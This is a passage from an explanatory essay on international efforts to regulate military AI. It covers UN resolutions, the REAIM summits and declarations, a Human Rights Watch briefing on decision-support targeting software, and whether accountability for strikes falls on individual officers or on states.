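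The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), stresses the importance of the human role in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability". This statement is in the preamble, where states explain their reasons. In the operative paragraphs, the Assembly asks states to hold further talks and to finish the experts' text.

More than 150 states evidently agree that something should be done. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations, and neither Russia nor the United States could veto them. But a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join, and Russia already calls it counterproductive to discuss the subject anywhere else.

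### Voluntary promises

Governments have also made political commitments, which no court can enforce. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states later endorsed. Leah West took the phrase "appropriate care" from this declaration.

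The declaration covers all military AI, including software that only advises. It calls for accountability within a responsible human chain of command, and for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses. States should also make sure that a system's data sources and documentation are "transparent to and auditable by" their own defence staff. This is close to the traceability that negotiators in the weapons talks later dropped. American officials had evidently been willing to recommend such records as good practice, which suggests that the dispute in Geneva was more about whether to make the practice law than whether armies should follow it.

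At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that extended the sentence from 2019 to every military use of AI. It says that humans remain responsible and accountable for the effects, and that this responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". If the commander's government in the clinic case had endorsed the blueprint, it could not consistently have blamed the ranking software.

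Support was weaker at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 delegations attended and the discussion included calls to define responsibility across the entire chain of command and throughout a weapon's life cycle. Only 35 states endorsed the closing document, "Pathways to Action", and the United States and China did not.

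### Software that only advises

The weapons talks would have done little to protect the patients in the clinic. They most likely don't cover the headquarters' software, because a commander approved the strike. The same goes for Maven at Minab and, on the available accounts, Lavender in Gaza. The December 2025 draft included a request that states reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. The problem is at least as serious for an officer who has 200 recommendations to approve.

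SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI. That discussion takes place mainly through a separate series of General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly adopted the first, on AI in the military domain, in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A later one, resolution 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 between governments, researchers, campaigners and others.

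The exchanges put decision support on the UN's agenda, but they were discussions and could not impose rules. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing written for the exchanges, gives some idea of what rules might cover. It concentrates on software that helps people choose targets and estimate civilian harm, and leaves out autonomous weapons because the organisation wants a separate treaty for them.

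Its most useful argument is that an army should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for failing to take precautions. In the clinic case, this would shift attention from the commander to whoever demanded 200 files a day. The existing duty arguably implies this already, but the excuse would be harder to use if a government said so explicitly.

The briefing also calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states can guarantee meaningful human control and require the four qualities that the weapons report dropped. Under this moratorium, the headquarters would have had to switch off its ranking software, although it could presumably have kept a program that only warned of possible hospitals. Armed forces that have just used such tools to plan a war are unlikely to agree to the moratorium.

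Human Rights Watch also criticises the REAIM documents and the Political Declaration, because it thinks vague talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have. This is a fair warning about how governments may use such documents. But these are the only international texts so far in which a large group of states has applied the rule about machines to decision-support software, which only recommends.

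### A new duty or an old one?

Governments have been fairly open that the September report adds no new duties. France and Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not writing a treaty. Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text created no new obligations and that each "must" reflected only what a state was already bound to do, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair invited further comments, and nobody spoke. That silence does not make Türkiye's reading binding on anyone else, but it would now be hard to argue that the report created new law.

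The 1949 Geneva Conventions already require states to prosecute grave breaches and suppress other violations. States are also responsible for what their armed forces do.

The December draft required states to "ensure individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons, but in accordance with their obligations under humanitarian law, which doesn't require anyone to answer for a careful officer's honest mistake. Without that qualification, somebody would have had to answer for such a mistake, perhaps by explaining it to the families or giving up a post. The draft said only that states "should" adopt the measures that would have required more of many armies, such as understandable interfaces.

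The sentence still has some value, because a government that has accepted it in Geneva will find it awkward to tell a court or a parliament that the machine was responsible. But it guards only against impunity. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. If they don't, the sentence can help to make a scapegoat of the officer who pressed the button.

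To protect him as well, an instrument would have to impose duties on the people above him. States would have to test how the weapon behaves near civilians, tell him the results and keep the logs. The experts have already discussed wording for most of this, and could restore it before 2028 if Russia and the United States allow it.
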